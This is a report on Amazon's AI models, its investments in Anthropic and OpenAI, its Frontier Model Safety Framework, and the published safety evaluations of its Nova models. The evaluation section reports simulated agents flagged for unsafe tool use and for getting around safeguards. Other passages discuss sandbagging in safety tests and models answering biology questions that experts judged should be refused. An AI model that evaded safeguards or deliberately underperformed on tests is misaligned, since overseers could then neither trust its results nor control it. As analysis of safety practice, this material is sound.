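# Amazon's frontier AI models, safety framework and policy commitments

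## What AI models does Amazon build, and how good are they?

Amazon, the American retail and technology company, develops its own AI models. Through Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business, it also rents out computing power and sells access to other companies' models. It has invested heavily in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and more recently in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both companies are customers and suppliers of Amazon, as well as the strongest competitors of its own models.

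A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A model can drop out of this class as competing models improve. The label matters because Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, its February 2025 policy on when a model is too dangerous to release, concerns models of this kind.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. If a developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weights. Anyone can then download, run and modify it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A closed model stays on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. Bedrock, an AWS service, offers both open and closed models from Amazon and other companies.

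### From Titan to Nova

Amazon worked on machine learning long before it sold large language models, most visibly in Alexa, the voice assistant it introduced in 2014. In 2017 AWS added SageMaker, a service that customers use to build and train their own models.

Amazon introduced Titan, its first commercial family of large models, together with Bedrock in April 2023. Titan covered text and later images. That August, chief executive Andy Jassy put Rohit Prasad, previously Alexa's head scientist, in charge of a central group for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. The group's main product was Nova, a family of closed models launched in December 2024. It included text models in several sizes, the image generator Canvas and the video generator Reel. Premier, the largest first-generation model, followed in 2025.

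Amazon introduced its second generation of models, Nova 2, in December 2025. Its technical report described four models: Lite for low-cost everyday work, Pro for harder problems, Omni for mixed text, images, video and audio, and Sonic for spoken conversation. Developers could set how long Lite, Pro and Omni reasoned before answering, which let them balance cost against accuracy. On the same day, Amazon introduced Nova Forge, a service that lets a customer start from a partly trained Nova model and mix its own data into the remaining training.

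Nova 2 was a large improvement on Amazon's earlier models, which were weak. On AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test, Nova Premier had answered 17.3% of the problems correctly, and Nova 2 Pro answered 92.3%. Amazon wrote that Pro matched or exceeded Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview "across broad benchmarks". Its own tables only partly support this. Nova 2 Pro scored higher than all three on following instructions and on a test set for customer service in telecommunications. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, it scored 81.6, while the other three scored 87 or more.

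Pro was further behind in software engineering. Amazon's headline score on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports, was 70.0%, which Pro reached with extra computation and Amazon's own supporting software. Without them, Pro solved 61.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77.2% and GPT-5.1 solved 76.3%. Coding was by then one of the main reasons businesses bought these models, so this weakness was a commercial disadvantage.

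### A change of leadership and of plan

Jassy reorganised Amazon's AI work within weeks of the Nova 2 launch. Prasad left at the end of 2025, and Peter DeSantis, a long-serving AWS executive, took over a combined division for AI models, custom chips and quantum computing. In June 2026 DeSantis told CNBC that Amazon's models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the largest and most demanding work, as Stan (2026) reported in *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*. He hoped Amazon would be among the leaders within a year, and counted on its chips and proprietary data to get there.

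Amazon began winding down most of the Nova line the next month. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, listed Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas among the models being retired. Omni had been on the market or approaching release for less than eight months. Amazon would keep supporting existing customers, but it no longer prioritized developing these models and was moving the resources to one new frontier model due at re:Invent, the annual AWS conference. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul* (2026) gave the same list. Both accounts rely on a single Business Insider article with unnamed sources, though later events fit it well. Amazon released no further Nova models, and the new model appeared on schedule.

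A team named Frontier Model Research built the new model. *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon had assembled the team 11 months earlier under DeSantis, which matches the date of Jassy's reorganisation. In December 2025, Jassy chose Pieter Abbeel to lead it, a robotics researcher who had joined Amazon in 2024 through its deal with the startup Covariant. Constantin still named Abbeel as the team's leader at the end of July 2026. DeSantis presented the finished model in Las Vegas.

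### Ergo

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026 for software engineering and agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task by itself, using tools and checking results as it goes. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion at a time, according to Gillin's *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (2026). This design, called a mixture of experts, splits much of the network into smaller parts, and a routing component picks a few of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). TrustList's *Ergo launch* (2026), an entry in a software directory, reports that Ergo has 256 such parts and uses eight for each token, plus one that is always on. The entry also lists Ergo as text only, so unlike Nova 2 Pro, it cannot take in screenshots or diagrams.

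The design reduces computation but not the memory needed, because a machine must hold all 1.1 trillion parameters in memory. The smallest version that TrustList lists takes up 626 gigabytes and the largest 2.22 terabytes. Running the model therefore requires a rack of data-centre hardware, and LeMagIT's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) judged that it would remain hard to run on a company's own premises.

Ergo's licence lets people run, modify and redistribute the model free of charge under an acceptable use policy, though most users will rent it from a hosting company. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), a company that offers Ergo as a service needs a separate agreement with Amazon if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. Smaller hosts can therefore undercut Bedrock without negotiating. Two days after the release,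 ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers, the cheapest of them 10% below Amazon's own price of $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens.

### How Ergo compares

Amazon (2026) published Ergo's scores on 12 benchmarks, three of its own and nine public ones. Seven scores appear below, alongside those of the strongest open-weights competitor (Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China), one of the strongest closed models (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2) and a previous-generation closed model (OpenAI's GPT-5.5).

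| Benchmark | Source of Ergo's score | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public, coding) | Amazon's run | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 69.2 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own, coding) | Amazon's run | 65.4 | 58.6 | 78.7 | 55.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own, very long tasks) | Amazon's run | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 | 7.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public, coding) | Amazon's run | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 13.1 |
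| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (public, science) | Amazon's run | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 | 6.3 |
| AutomationBench-AA (public, office work) | Independent leaderboard | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.4 | 47.3 |
| Briefcase-AA 1.1 (public, office work, Elo rating) | Independent leaderboard | 1615 | 1672 | 1783 | 1135 |

Ergo scores one point below Fable 5.2 on DeepSWE, but on Ultra Long Horizon it solves about one task in five, while Fable 5.2 solves nearly three in four. Amazon ran both models on both tests, so a difference in who did the testing cannot explain the contrast. A better explanation is that DeepSWE no longer separates strong models from weaker ones. GPT-5.5, which is a generation old, scores within six points of Fable 5.2 on DeepSWE but 65 points below it on Ultra Long Horizon. A high DeepSWE score shows that a model has reached a level that several others reached earlier. The Ultra Long Horizon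 tasks, where one early mistake can spoil hours of later work, separate the leading models much more clearly, and Ergo's score on them is far closer to GPT-5.5's than to Fable 5.2's.

DeSantis conceded at re:Invent that the newest closed models were still somewhat better than Ergo, but he called the gap small, Gillin reported. That description is fair for DeepSWE and routine office automation, but hard to reconcile with the results on long tasks or science. His claim that Ergo beats the best models from a few months earlier is better supported, since Ergo outscores GPT-5.5 on all 12 benchmarks and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 on 11.

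Amazon also chose comparisons that tend to favor Ergo. The bar charts at the top of its announcement rank Ergo second on DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA, but they omit Fable 5.2, which beats it on both and appears only in the full table lower down. Among open-weights models, Ergo comes first on all three of Amazon's own benchmarks but on only one of the nine public ones.

That last pattern has two possible explanations. Amazon argues that its private tasks are the most objective measure available because it drew them from its own businesses and kept their data out of training. This argument has some force, since public benchmarks do leak into training data. But when the same team builds a model for a certain kind of work and writes the tests for that work, the model will tend to do well on them even if no test questions leak. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without access to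 the tasks.

There is still little evidence from outside Amazon, and it agrees with the less favorable results in the table. EconoTimes' *Amazon's Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reported that Ergo ranked fourth among open models and 32nd overall on the Agent Arena Index, which compares models on agent tasks. Ergo led the next American open model, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small, by four points.

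Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines nine evaluations into a widely cited Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the nine, which include the last four benchmarks in the table above. Ergo trails Fable 5.2 on all four, by 6 points on AutomationBench-AA and by 49 on the science test. The other five include research-level physics and very hard general questions. Because Amazon specialised Ergo for coding and business tasks, it is likely to do worse on the index than on DeepSWE alone.

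Ergo stands out for its speed and price. On AI SWE it took an average of 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task. By Amazon's figures, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 needed roughly three and a half times as long and cost ten times as much. However, Opus 5.5 solved 85.3% of the tasks, while Ergo solved 65.4%. The Rundown AI advised buyers to count the cost of an accepted result, including retries and human review. As a first estimate, dividing cost by pass rate suggests that each solved task costs about an eighth as much with Ergo as with Opus 5.5. This estimate leaves out the work of finding and repairing the third of tasks that Ergo gets wrong. Where an hour of an engineer's time costs more than a hundred runs of the model, that work could easily cancel out the saving.

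Part of the speed comes from Amazon's hardware. Ergo produces more than 400 tokens a second on Trainium3, Amazon's current AI chip. A "Turbo" mode, which adds a second chip specialised for generating output, reaches 2,200. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reported that Turbo was still in limited preview and had no price, and that Amazon planned to tune its partners' models for the same hardware.

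### The stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI

While its own models lagged, Amazon invested in Anthropic, which had better ones. It agreed to invest up to $4 billion in September 2023 and raised the total to $8 billion in November 2024, remaining a minority investor. In return, Anthropic made AWS its main cloud and training provider and agreed to use Amazon's Trainium chips. The largest result so far is Project Rainier, a cluster of data centres that AWS opened in October 2025 with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, where Anthropic trains and runs Claude. The deal also gave Amazon a way to prove its chips, because few buyers would have trusted an unfamiliar alternative to Nvidia's unless a leading developer was already using it.

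In November 2025, OpenAI signed a seven-year contract to buy $38 billion of computing from AWS. In February 2026, Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, most of it conditional, and OpenAI expanded its AWS contract by $100 billion over eight years. Two months later, Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic and offered up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Stan puts Amazon's investment in Anthropic at $33 billion, which matches the total of Amazon's earlier and new investments only if it includes the $20 billion Amazon had yet to pay.

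Much of this money returns to Amazon, because each developer it invests in spends far more than the investment on Amazon's data centres. This secures demand for the data centres, but it also makes the return on them depend on the success of two companies that Amazon does not control.

Competition authorities have examined Amazon's stake in Anthropic but have not blocked it. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that the partnership fell outside its merger rules because Anthropic's British turnover and the companies' combined market share were too small. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission warned that such partnerships could lock developers in to one cloud provider and give the investor sensitive information about competitors, but the agency ordered no changes.

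### Selling everyone's models, and building one

The argument for Amazon remaining mainly a seller of other companies' models is that it earns money whichever model customers prefer, as Stan pointed out. Bedrock carries models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, as well as more than 100 open-weights models, including Chinese ones. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026), and heavy use of any model pays for data centres. On this view, building its own frontier model is a costly attempt to beat its best customers at what they do best. Amazon's record with its Nova models lends this view some support.

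But without its own models, Amazon would depend on companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sell directly to businesses and through other clouds, and which can raise their prices or favour another host. Having a usable model of its own puts Amazon in a better bargaining position. It also lets Amazon design the model, software and chips together, which is how it achieved Ergo's speed.

*AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports another reason, which DeSantis gave at re:Invent. He said customers want open weights, but for most of their work they can choose from only a few models, mainly from Chinese companies, and they worry about security, continuity of supply and new regulation. An American open-weight model of similar quality meets a demand that Claude and GPT cannot meet while both stay closed.

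Mike Gualtieri of the research firm Forrester told Herrera that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone", and compared it to Amazon's house versions of the products it sells for others. The comparison seems right, and it helps reconcile the two arguments. A house brand can succeed without being the best product if it is cheap and good enough for ordinary use. Customers with harder problems will keep buying Claude or GPT through Bedrock, so other companies mainly decide how the most capable models AWS sells are trained and released.

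## What does Amazon's safety framework require before a model is released?

The central promise of Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework of February 2025 is that the company will not deploy any frontier model it has developed that exceeds set risk thresholds "without appropriate safeguards in place". The framework follows from commitments Amazon endorsed at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Three of its eight pages cover the company's ordinary security practices.

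Amazon can still release a model that crosses a threshold, but it must first add protections and check that they work. The framework's effect therefore depends heavily on where the thresholds lie and who decides whether the protections are good enough.

Amazon calls the Framework a living document and commits to reviewing it at least once a year, so the first review was due by February 2026. A search found no revised version. Amazon still linked to the February 2025 version in a November 2025 report to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps an index of such policies called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025, the index marked the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as updated, but not Amazon's. Amazon may have reviewed the Framework since then and left it unchanged.

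### The three thresholds

Amazon's Framework sets three Critical Capability Thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it forbids deploying a model without appropriate safeguards. Two depend on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with other available tools. Researchers can measure uplift in a controlled trial by comparing the results of a group that has the model with those of a group that doesn't.

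| Threshold | Who gets help | What the model makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | A person with no expertise in the subject | Reliably producing and deploying such a weapon, with expert-level interactive instruction | Public research and other tools, such as internet search |
| Offensive cyber operations | A moderately skilled attacker, for example one with undergraduate-level knowledge | Discovering new, high-value vulnerabilities and automating their development and exploitation | Public research and other tools, such as internet search |
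| Automated AI research and development | No particular person, since the model replaces human researchers | Fully automating the research, development and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risk | No baseline given |

These thresholds are high. A model that guided a novice through most, but not all, of the work on a biological weapon would stay below the first. The research threshold is higher still, because the model must do all of a laboratory's research without people, and the models it produces must also be dangerous.

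Other developers begin to act earlier, according to policies quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's lower threshold for AI research applies once a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineering assistant. Anthropic's policy at the time had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Both companies also had a higher weapons threshold for models that help people who are already capable. OpenAI's covered help to experts designing new threats, and Anthropic's covered help to state weapons programmes. Amazon has no equivalent, so a model that was useful only to trained virologists could fall below its threshold.

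Amazon measures uplift against "publicly available" tools, but its wording leaves open whether these include today's very capable AI models. If they do, Amazon's own model provides uplift only where it beats them, and every competitor's release makes the threshold harder to reach. Ergo, which is weaker than the best closed models, might then show almost no uplift. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind by comparing with a world without generative AI. Amazon's example of a baseline is internet search, which suggests the stricter reading, where AI models are excluded.

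The looser reading is defensible because a model that gives attackers nothing new does little extra harm. But if every developer reasoned this way, each could justify its release by pointing to the others' models, and the help available to attackers would keep growing without anyone crossing a threshold.

### From test to decision

Amazon commits to testing its frontier models during training and before deployment. It will also retest a deployed model before any major update that could meaningfully improve its abilities. The Framework does not set a fixed interval between tests, whether in months or in computing power.

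The first stage is a "maximal capability evaluation", meant to find the most a model can do in the three areas. Testers usually do this by removing the model's tendency to refuse, giving it tools and allowing many attempts, but Amazon does not describe its own technique. Amazon says it uses automated benchmarks, uplift studies, and red-teaming, in which experts from Amazon, specialist firms and universities try to make a model produce harmful results. It accepts that a single test will rarely be enough to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it names no score that would count as crossing one.

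If a model crosses a threshold, Amazon adds Safety Measures to stop users from drawing out the dangerous ability, and Security Measures to stop people from stealing the weights or disabling the protections. Its examples of Safety Measures include removing hazardous material from training data, training the model to behave safely, and using filters to block or rewrite dangerous prompts and answers. Amazon also tries to make models resist malicious fine-tuning, which is further training by a customer. For security, it encrypts model data, isolates the computers that hold it, and restricts access to approved staff with hardware tokens.

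Nearly all of these were already Amazon's practice in February 2025, so it is hard to tell what crossing a threshold would add. An appendix mentions that more advanced security is under development for models at that level, but doesn't describe it. Google DeepMind's policy is more specific about security, since it recommends a numbered security level for each dangerous capability.

In the second stage, a "safeguards evaluation", Amazon tests the model with its protections in place. If the protections do not reduce the risk appropriately, Amazon cannot release the model until it has found and added better ones.

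The testing team must report any result above a threshold to the senior vice-president responsible for developing the model, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Amazon's senior leadership then reviews the plan for protections, approves the protections and considers the safeguards evaluation as part of a "go/no-go decision". At launch, Amazon publishes "information about the frontier model evaluation" in documents such as service cards. A short paragraph would be enough to meet this commitment. Amazon does not promise to publish scores or to disclose that a model crossed a threshold.

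Suppose Amazon builds a closed coding model for Bedrock. Its testers recruit 40 people with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking and ask them to find and exploit an unknown flaw in widely used software. Two of the 20 people with only search engines and ordinary tools succeed, compared with 11 of the 20 who also have the model, which automates most of the work. The Framework sets no numerical threshold for "material uplift", so the testers must judge whether this result qualifies. They decide that it does and report it, and Amazon holds the release.

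The development team trains the model to refuse requests for exploits, adds filters to Bedrock and tightens the limits on fine-tuning. Red-teamers still obtain a working exploit in 3% of attempts against the protected model. The Framework's closest thing to a standard is its example of a successful safeguard, which prevents "reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors". An executive could argue that 3% is far from reliable. The security officer could answer that an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success. Senior leaders could accept either argument and still comply with the Framework.

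The model in this example is closed, so Amazon could still tighten the filters or withdraw the model after release. METR points out that deployment safeguards work only while the developer keeps the weights secure, which is a problem for an open-weights model such as Ergo.

### What the promise leaves out

The Framework has one threshold in each area and no warning level below it. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta grade at least some risks in steps, so that precautions can begin before a model reaches the most dangerous level. Amazon's tests during training may show that a model is approaching the threshold, but the Framework does not then require Amazon to do anything new, and the testers do not have to tell senior leadership.

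The framework also largely leaves out internal use. Its central promise is about models that Amazon will "deploy", but a later passage narrows this to models "publicly deployed". Once tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, Amazon must secure the model but may keep training it and using it internally. This gap matters most for automated AI research, because a model that could replace a laboratory's researchers would create that risk while working in the laboratory, before any customer had access. Google DeepMind's policy requires a review before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches its thresholds for AI research. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies, but not in Amazon's.

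This choice fits the view of Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, who argued in November 2026 that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" (Moore, *'Get the foundation right'*, 2026). He was talking about AI in general, not answering critics of the Framework. Still, a policy can include both a rule for stopping development and other precautions, as most of the policies METR compared do.

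Two of Amazon's three thresholds cover abilities that are dangerous if people misuse them, and the third covers automated research that speeds up the making of dangerous models. None covers a model that deceives its developers, resists correction or sabotages their work. Anthropic's policy at the time had no separate threshold for such behavior either. Google DeepMind, however, has exploratory levels for reasoning that could let a model escape oversight, and xAI limits how often its models may lie in a standard test. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly in a safety test, as a subject for research. Sandbagging would also undermine Amazon's misuse tests, because a maximal capability evaluation reveals a model's limits only if the model performs at its best.

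Amazon's senior leadership decides whether a safeguard is "appropriate". The senior vice-president, one of the three recipients of a bad test result, also runs the team that built the model and presumably wants to release it. Outsiders take part in testing, and Amazon told the OECD that it uses independent experts "where appropriate", but the Framework gives them no power to publish their findings or stop a release. It includes no independent audit of Amazon's compliance and no penalty for breaking the promise.

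California law may make some of Amazon's commitments enforceable. Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the law firm ZwillGen advises that misleading statements may now lead to civil liability. The law applies to Amazon only if it meets the definition of a large frontier developer. Even then, a regulator would find it hard to prove a breach of a promise that depends on the word "appropriate". A promise to publish test information, or to test before release, would be easier to enforce.

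### Models made by other companies

The Framework applies only to frontier models "developed by Amazon", but AWS also sells more capable models from other companies. Ergo trails the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on Amazon's own coding test, and skill in writing software overlaps with skill in finding and exploiting its flaws. The Framework therefore does not cover the models on AWS that are most likely to cross its cyber threshold.

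AWS customers can also run Claude inside their own data centres, under an arrangement described in Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), which came out the day after Ergo.

In June 2026, Austin Globe's *Amazon voiced security worries over Anthropic AI models* reported that Amazon CEO Andy Jassy had raised security risks in Anthropic's most advanced models with senior Trump administration officials before the government imposed new restrictions on those models. The Framework contains no rule for testing a partner's model, limiting its sale or refusing to carry it, so it gave Jassy no procedure for such a case.

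Amazon has good reasons to leave most of the testing to the original developer. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own safety policies and, unlike a reseller, can examine their models during training. AWS teams also look for abuse across its cloud and remove offenders, whichever model they use. But Bedrock also carries models from Mistral and Chinese developers, none of which were among the twelve companies with published policies in METR's comparison. Buyers of those models on Bedrock may have no safety thresholds to rely on, from either Amazon or the developer.

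### How outsiders rate it

METR checked the twelve policies for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting deployment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had all nine. Amazon had eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and NVIDIA five each, and Cohere four.

That puts Amazon in the upper part of the list, but METR recorded only whether a policy contained an element, not how strong the element was. For example, Amazon and Anthropic both get credit for accountability, although Anthropic has committed to third-party audits and Amazon has not. A policy with exact figures can also be lenient. One of xAI's limits allows a model to be dishonest in just under half of the cases in a test. That limit is still easier to check than Amazon's wording, because an outsider with the test results could tell whether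 xAI had kept to it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judges the whole field more harshly, describing companies' safety frameworks as having "weak teeth". It lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as having new or updated frameworks, but finds that even these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority for decisions. Amazon's framework lacks the first two. It is somewhat better on authority because it names the officers who must receive a bad result, though the term "senior leadership" leaves it unclear who makes the final decision.

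Competitors have also rewritten their policies since METR compared them. Anthropic's policy has gone from version 2.2 to 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Meta's newer framework explains how the company will "demonstrate externally" that its safeguards are sufficient, which Amazon has not committed to doing. A newer policy can also be weaker, and the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse a change it made in version 3.0.

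Amazon's best answer to these criticisms is in the Framework itself, where it thanks METR for feedback and says it expects to revise its thresholds and tests as the science improves. In early 2025 there was little agreement on how to measure uplift, so general wording was understandable. Amazon did consult a knowledgeable critic, but METR's feedback doesn't show what Amazon changed as a result. METR also warns that listing a policy in its index does not mean endorsing it.

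Amazon restated its position in September 2026, during a public dispute over whether AI companies should slow down. "We don't see it as a choice between progress and safety," a spokesperson said in Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). The spokesperson said companies should release models when they are "ready and safe", but did not support a slowdown. The thresholds and safeguards in the Framework, then 19 months old, were still so general that Amazon could decide what "safe" meant.

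## What have Amazon's safety tests and releases shown?

Amazon's Responsible AI team published an evaluation of Nova Premier under the Framework in July 2025 and one of Nova 2 Lite in January 2026. It concluded both times that the model crossed none of the three thresholds and was safe to release. The evidence is more mixed than those conclusions, and there is far less of it for Ergo, a much stronger model.

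### Nova Premier

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) compares Premier with Nova Pro, an earlier and weaker Amazon model, but gives no results for competitors' models.

The weapons tests started with automated benchmarks. WMDP tests knowledge that could contribute to a weapon, using multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing scores about 25%. Premier got 84% of the 1,273 biology questions right, two points more than Pro, and 66% of the 408 chemistry questions, three points more. Its lead was larger on questions about practical laboratory work. ProtocolQA consists of 108 laboratory procedures, each with a planted error, and Premier picked the right correction for 48% of them, against Pro's 34%. BioLP-Bench asks for similar diagnoses in free text, which a language model grades. Premier scored 23%, more than double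 Pro's score.

Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, then asked Premier 120 questions, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. Premier refused 17%, partly deflected 18%, and directly answered the other 65% (78 questions), including 44 that the firm's experts had marked "Definitely Should Not Respond". Amazon reports this as a 61% false-negative rate without stating the denominator, but that rate would imply the experts had marked about 72 questions that way. Three experts scored each response, and the direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

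That is a poor result for Premier's refusal training. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons, and it described its own analysis as limited and exploratory. Amazon lists this work under uplift studies, but the work did not compare how people performed a task with and without the model. It showed that Premier often gives accurate answers to questions it should refuse. The threshold depends on whether a novice would get further with those answers than with a search engine, which the work did not test.

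Premier showed more cybersecurity knowledge than Pro but no more practical skill. The practical test was 40 capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a program or system to recover a hidden string. According to Amazon's later figures, each model solved one challenge without hints and three with them. Amazon's security staff also tried to get Premier to write malware that detection software would miss, and to find serious flaws in old, unpatched versions of open-source projects. They judged its guardrails capable but published no counts.

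To test Premier on automated research, Krishna and colleagues used RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended machine-learning tasks. In one task, Premier had to repair a language model with a corrupted component. It worked out the model's hidden dimensions from error messages, then submitted a file that the scoring program could not load. METR manually rescored Premier's work on six tasks and found every solution either broken or well short of the reference.

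Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which copies of the model worked together or competed on a research goal, in scenarios that an adversarial AI agent had written. Judge models flagged 32.2% of Premier's agents for behaviour such as unsafe tool use or getting around safeguards, compared with 17.4% of Pro's. Amazon attributed the increase to Premier's more complex interactions and found on review that nothing had crossed a threshold. However, the Framework has no threshold for a model that evades its safeguards, and it attached no consequence to the increase. METR checked the logs for early signs of sabotage or strategic deception and saw none.

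Amazon used no pass mark when it decided to release Premier. In each of the three areas, it compared the evidence with the wording of the threshold and judged that Premier did not reach it. The Framework therefore required no additional safeguards, and Amazon declared the model safe. Amazon also wrote in its summary that external reviewers agreed Premier "remains safe for public release", but the findings it attributes to those reviewers are narrower. METR's verdict covered automated research, Nemesys's covered biology, and Amazon named no outside reviewer for the cyber tests.

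### Nova 2 Lite

*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports many of the same tests on Lite, which was already generally available. The stronger Nova 2 Pro was still in preview, and Amazon promised reports on other Nova models once they became generally available.

| Benchmark | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
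|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory errors, multiple choice) | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-Bench (laboratory errors, free text) | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Capture-the-flag, without hints | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Capture-the-flag, with hints | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

Lite's lead over Premier on ProtocolQA is only one question, and its gain in capture-the-flag is three challenges out of 40, which could be luck. More strikingly, both models beat expert virologists on a test that asks how to fix problems in difficult virology experiments. The experts average 22.1%, even with internet access. These scores suggest that the models could be useful to people with training, and Amazon has no threshold for that kind of help. They don't mean that a novice could make a weapon, because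 answering questions about an experiment is much easier than carrying one out.

Nemesys ran a far larger study this time, with nearly 800 participants, and found that Lite stayed below the "overall" weapons threshold but gave meaningful uplift in the radiological domain, where it improved the scientific and technical parts of attack planning. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for those topics. This is the best example so far of safety testing leading to a product change, and Amazon acted even though, by its own account, the model had not crossed a threshold. The automated benchmarks, which were mostly about biology and chemistry, could not have revealed the problem.

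Amazon does not fully explain what it means by "overall". The threshold concerns helping a non-expert produce and deploy "a CBRN weapon", so help with one type of weapon should be enough to cross it. Amazon says Lite was below the threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but does not separately address radiological ones. It also did not publish the size of the uplift or any test of whether the new filters removed it.

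The cyber tests also became more realistic. Amazon connected Lite to Hack The Box, a training platform with simulated company networks, and tested it first alone, then with extra context, and finally alongside a person. The testers saw only a marginal improvement, in cloud security, and concluded that Lite would not help a moderately skilled attacker find and exploit new high-value flaws.

On RE-Bench, Lite found one valid solution by trial and error, failed to repair the corrupted model, and overlooked the training step in a third task. METR agreed that Lite was below the research threshold. The report's introduction mentions multi-agent stress tests, but Amazon published no simulation results for Lite, so readers cannot tell whether the flagged behaviour that had risen with Premier increased again.

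### How far the scores can be trusted

A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability, or that the testers failed to elicit it. Better prompts, better tools and more attempts can raise the score. Amazon scored Premier's cyber benchmarks on a single response per item, whereas an attacker can try hundreds of times.

Premier's filters were also on for at least some of the tests. In one capture-the-flag challenge, Premier planned an attack correctly until a content filter blocked the final step, and Amazon counted the challenge as a failure. The result is useful evidence about the filter, but it does not measure Premier's full capability. METR noticed the same problem in the simulations and advised Amazon to repeat some of them with safeguards disabled.

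Amazon also attributed several of Premier's failures to restraint learned in training. If that is right, the scores understate what the model could do for someone who bypassed that training. But the explanation is sometimes unconvincing. When Lite answered four bytes to a question whose correct answer was eight, Krishna and colleagues wrote that it "avoided completing" the challenge, though this looks more like a mistake.

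Benchmarks also measure harm only indirectly. A high score can exaggerate the danger, because someone who can answer questions about toxins may still be unable to obtain materials or keep a culture alive. A model with mediocre scores may still help a novice past the one step where he would have given up. Controlled studies with people come closer to measuring how much a model helps someone cause harm, so the missing figures from the 800-person study matter more than another point on WMDP.

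Finally, Amazon judges its own models. Outside testers reduce this problem most when they collect their own evidence, as Nemesys did. METR worked mainly from transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied, though for Lite it also received information that helped it rule out severe under-testing. METR published its verdict on Lite in its own words, which is better than a developer's paraphrase. It had also commented on drafts of Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, so it was applying a standard it had helped shape. Outside testing of cyber capabilities would be the most useful addition, because Amazon's models have improved most at coding.

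### Ergo and the problem of open weights

A search found no published evaluation of Ergo under the Framework as of 5 December 2026, four days after its release. Amazon may well have tested the model, because the Framework requires testing before deployment. A short notice would satisfy the Framework's publication rule, and the search could easily have missed one. Both Nova reports appeared about two months after their models went on sale, so a detailed report on Ergo may follow.

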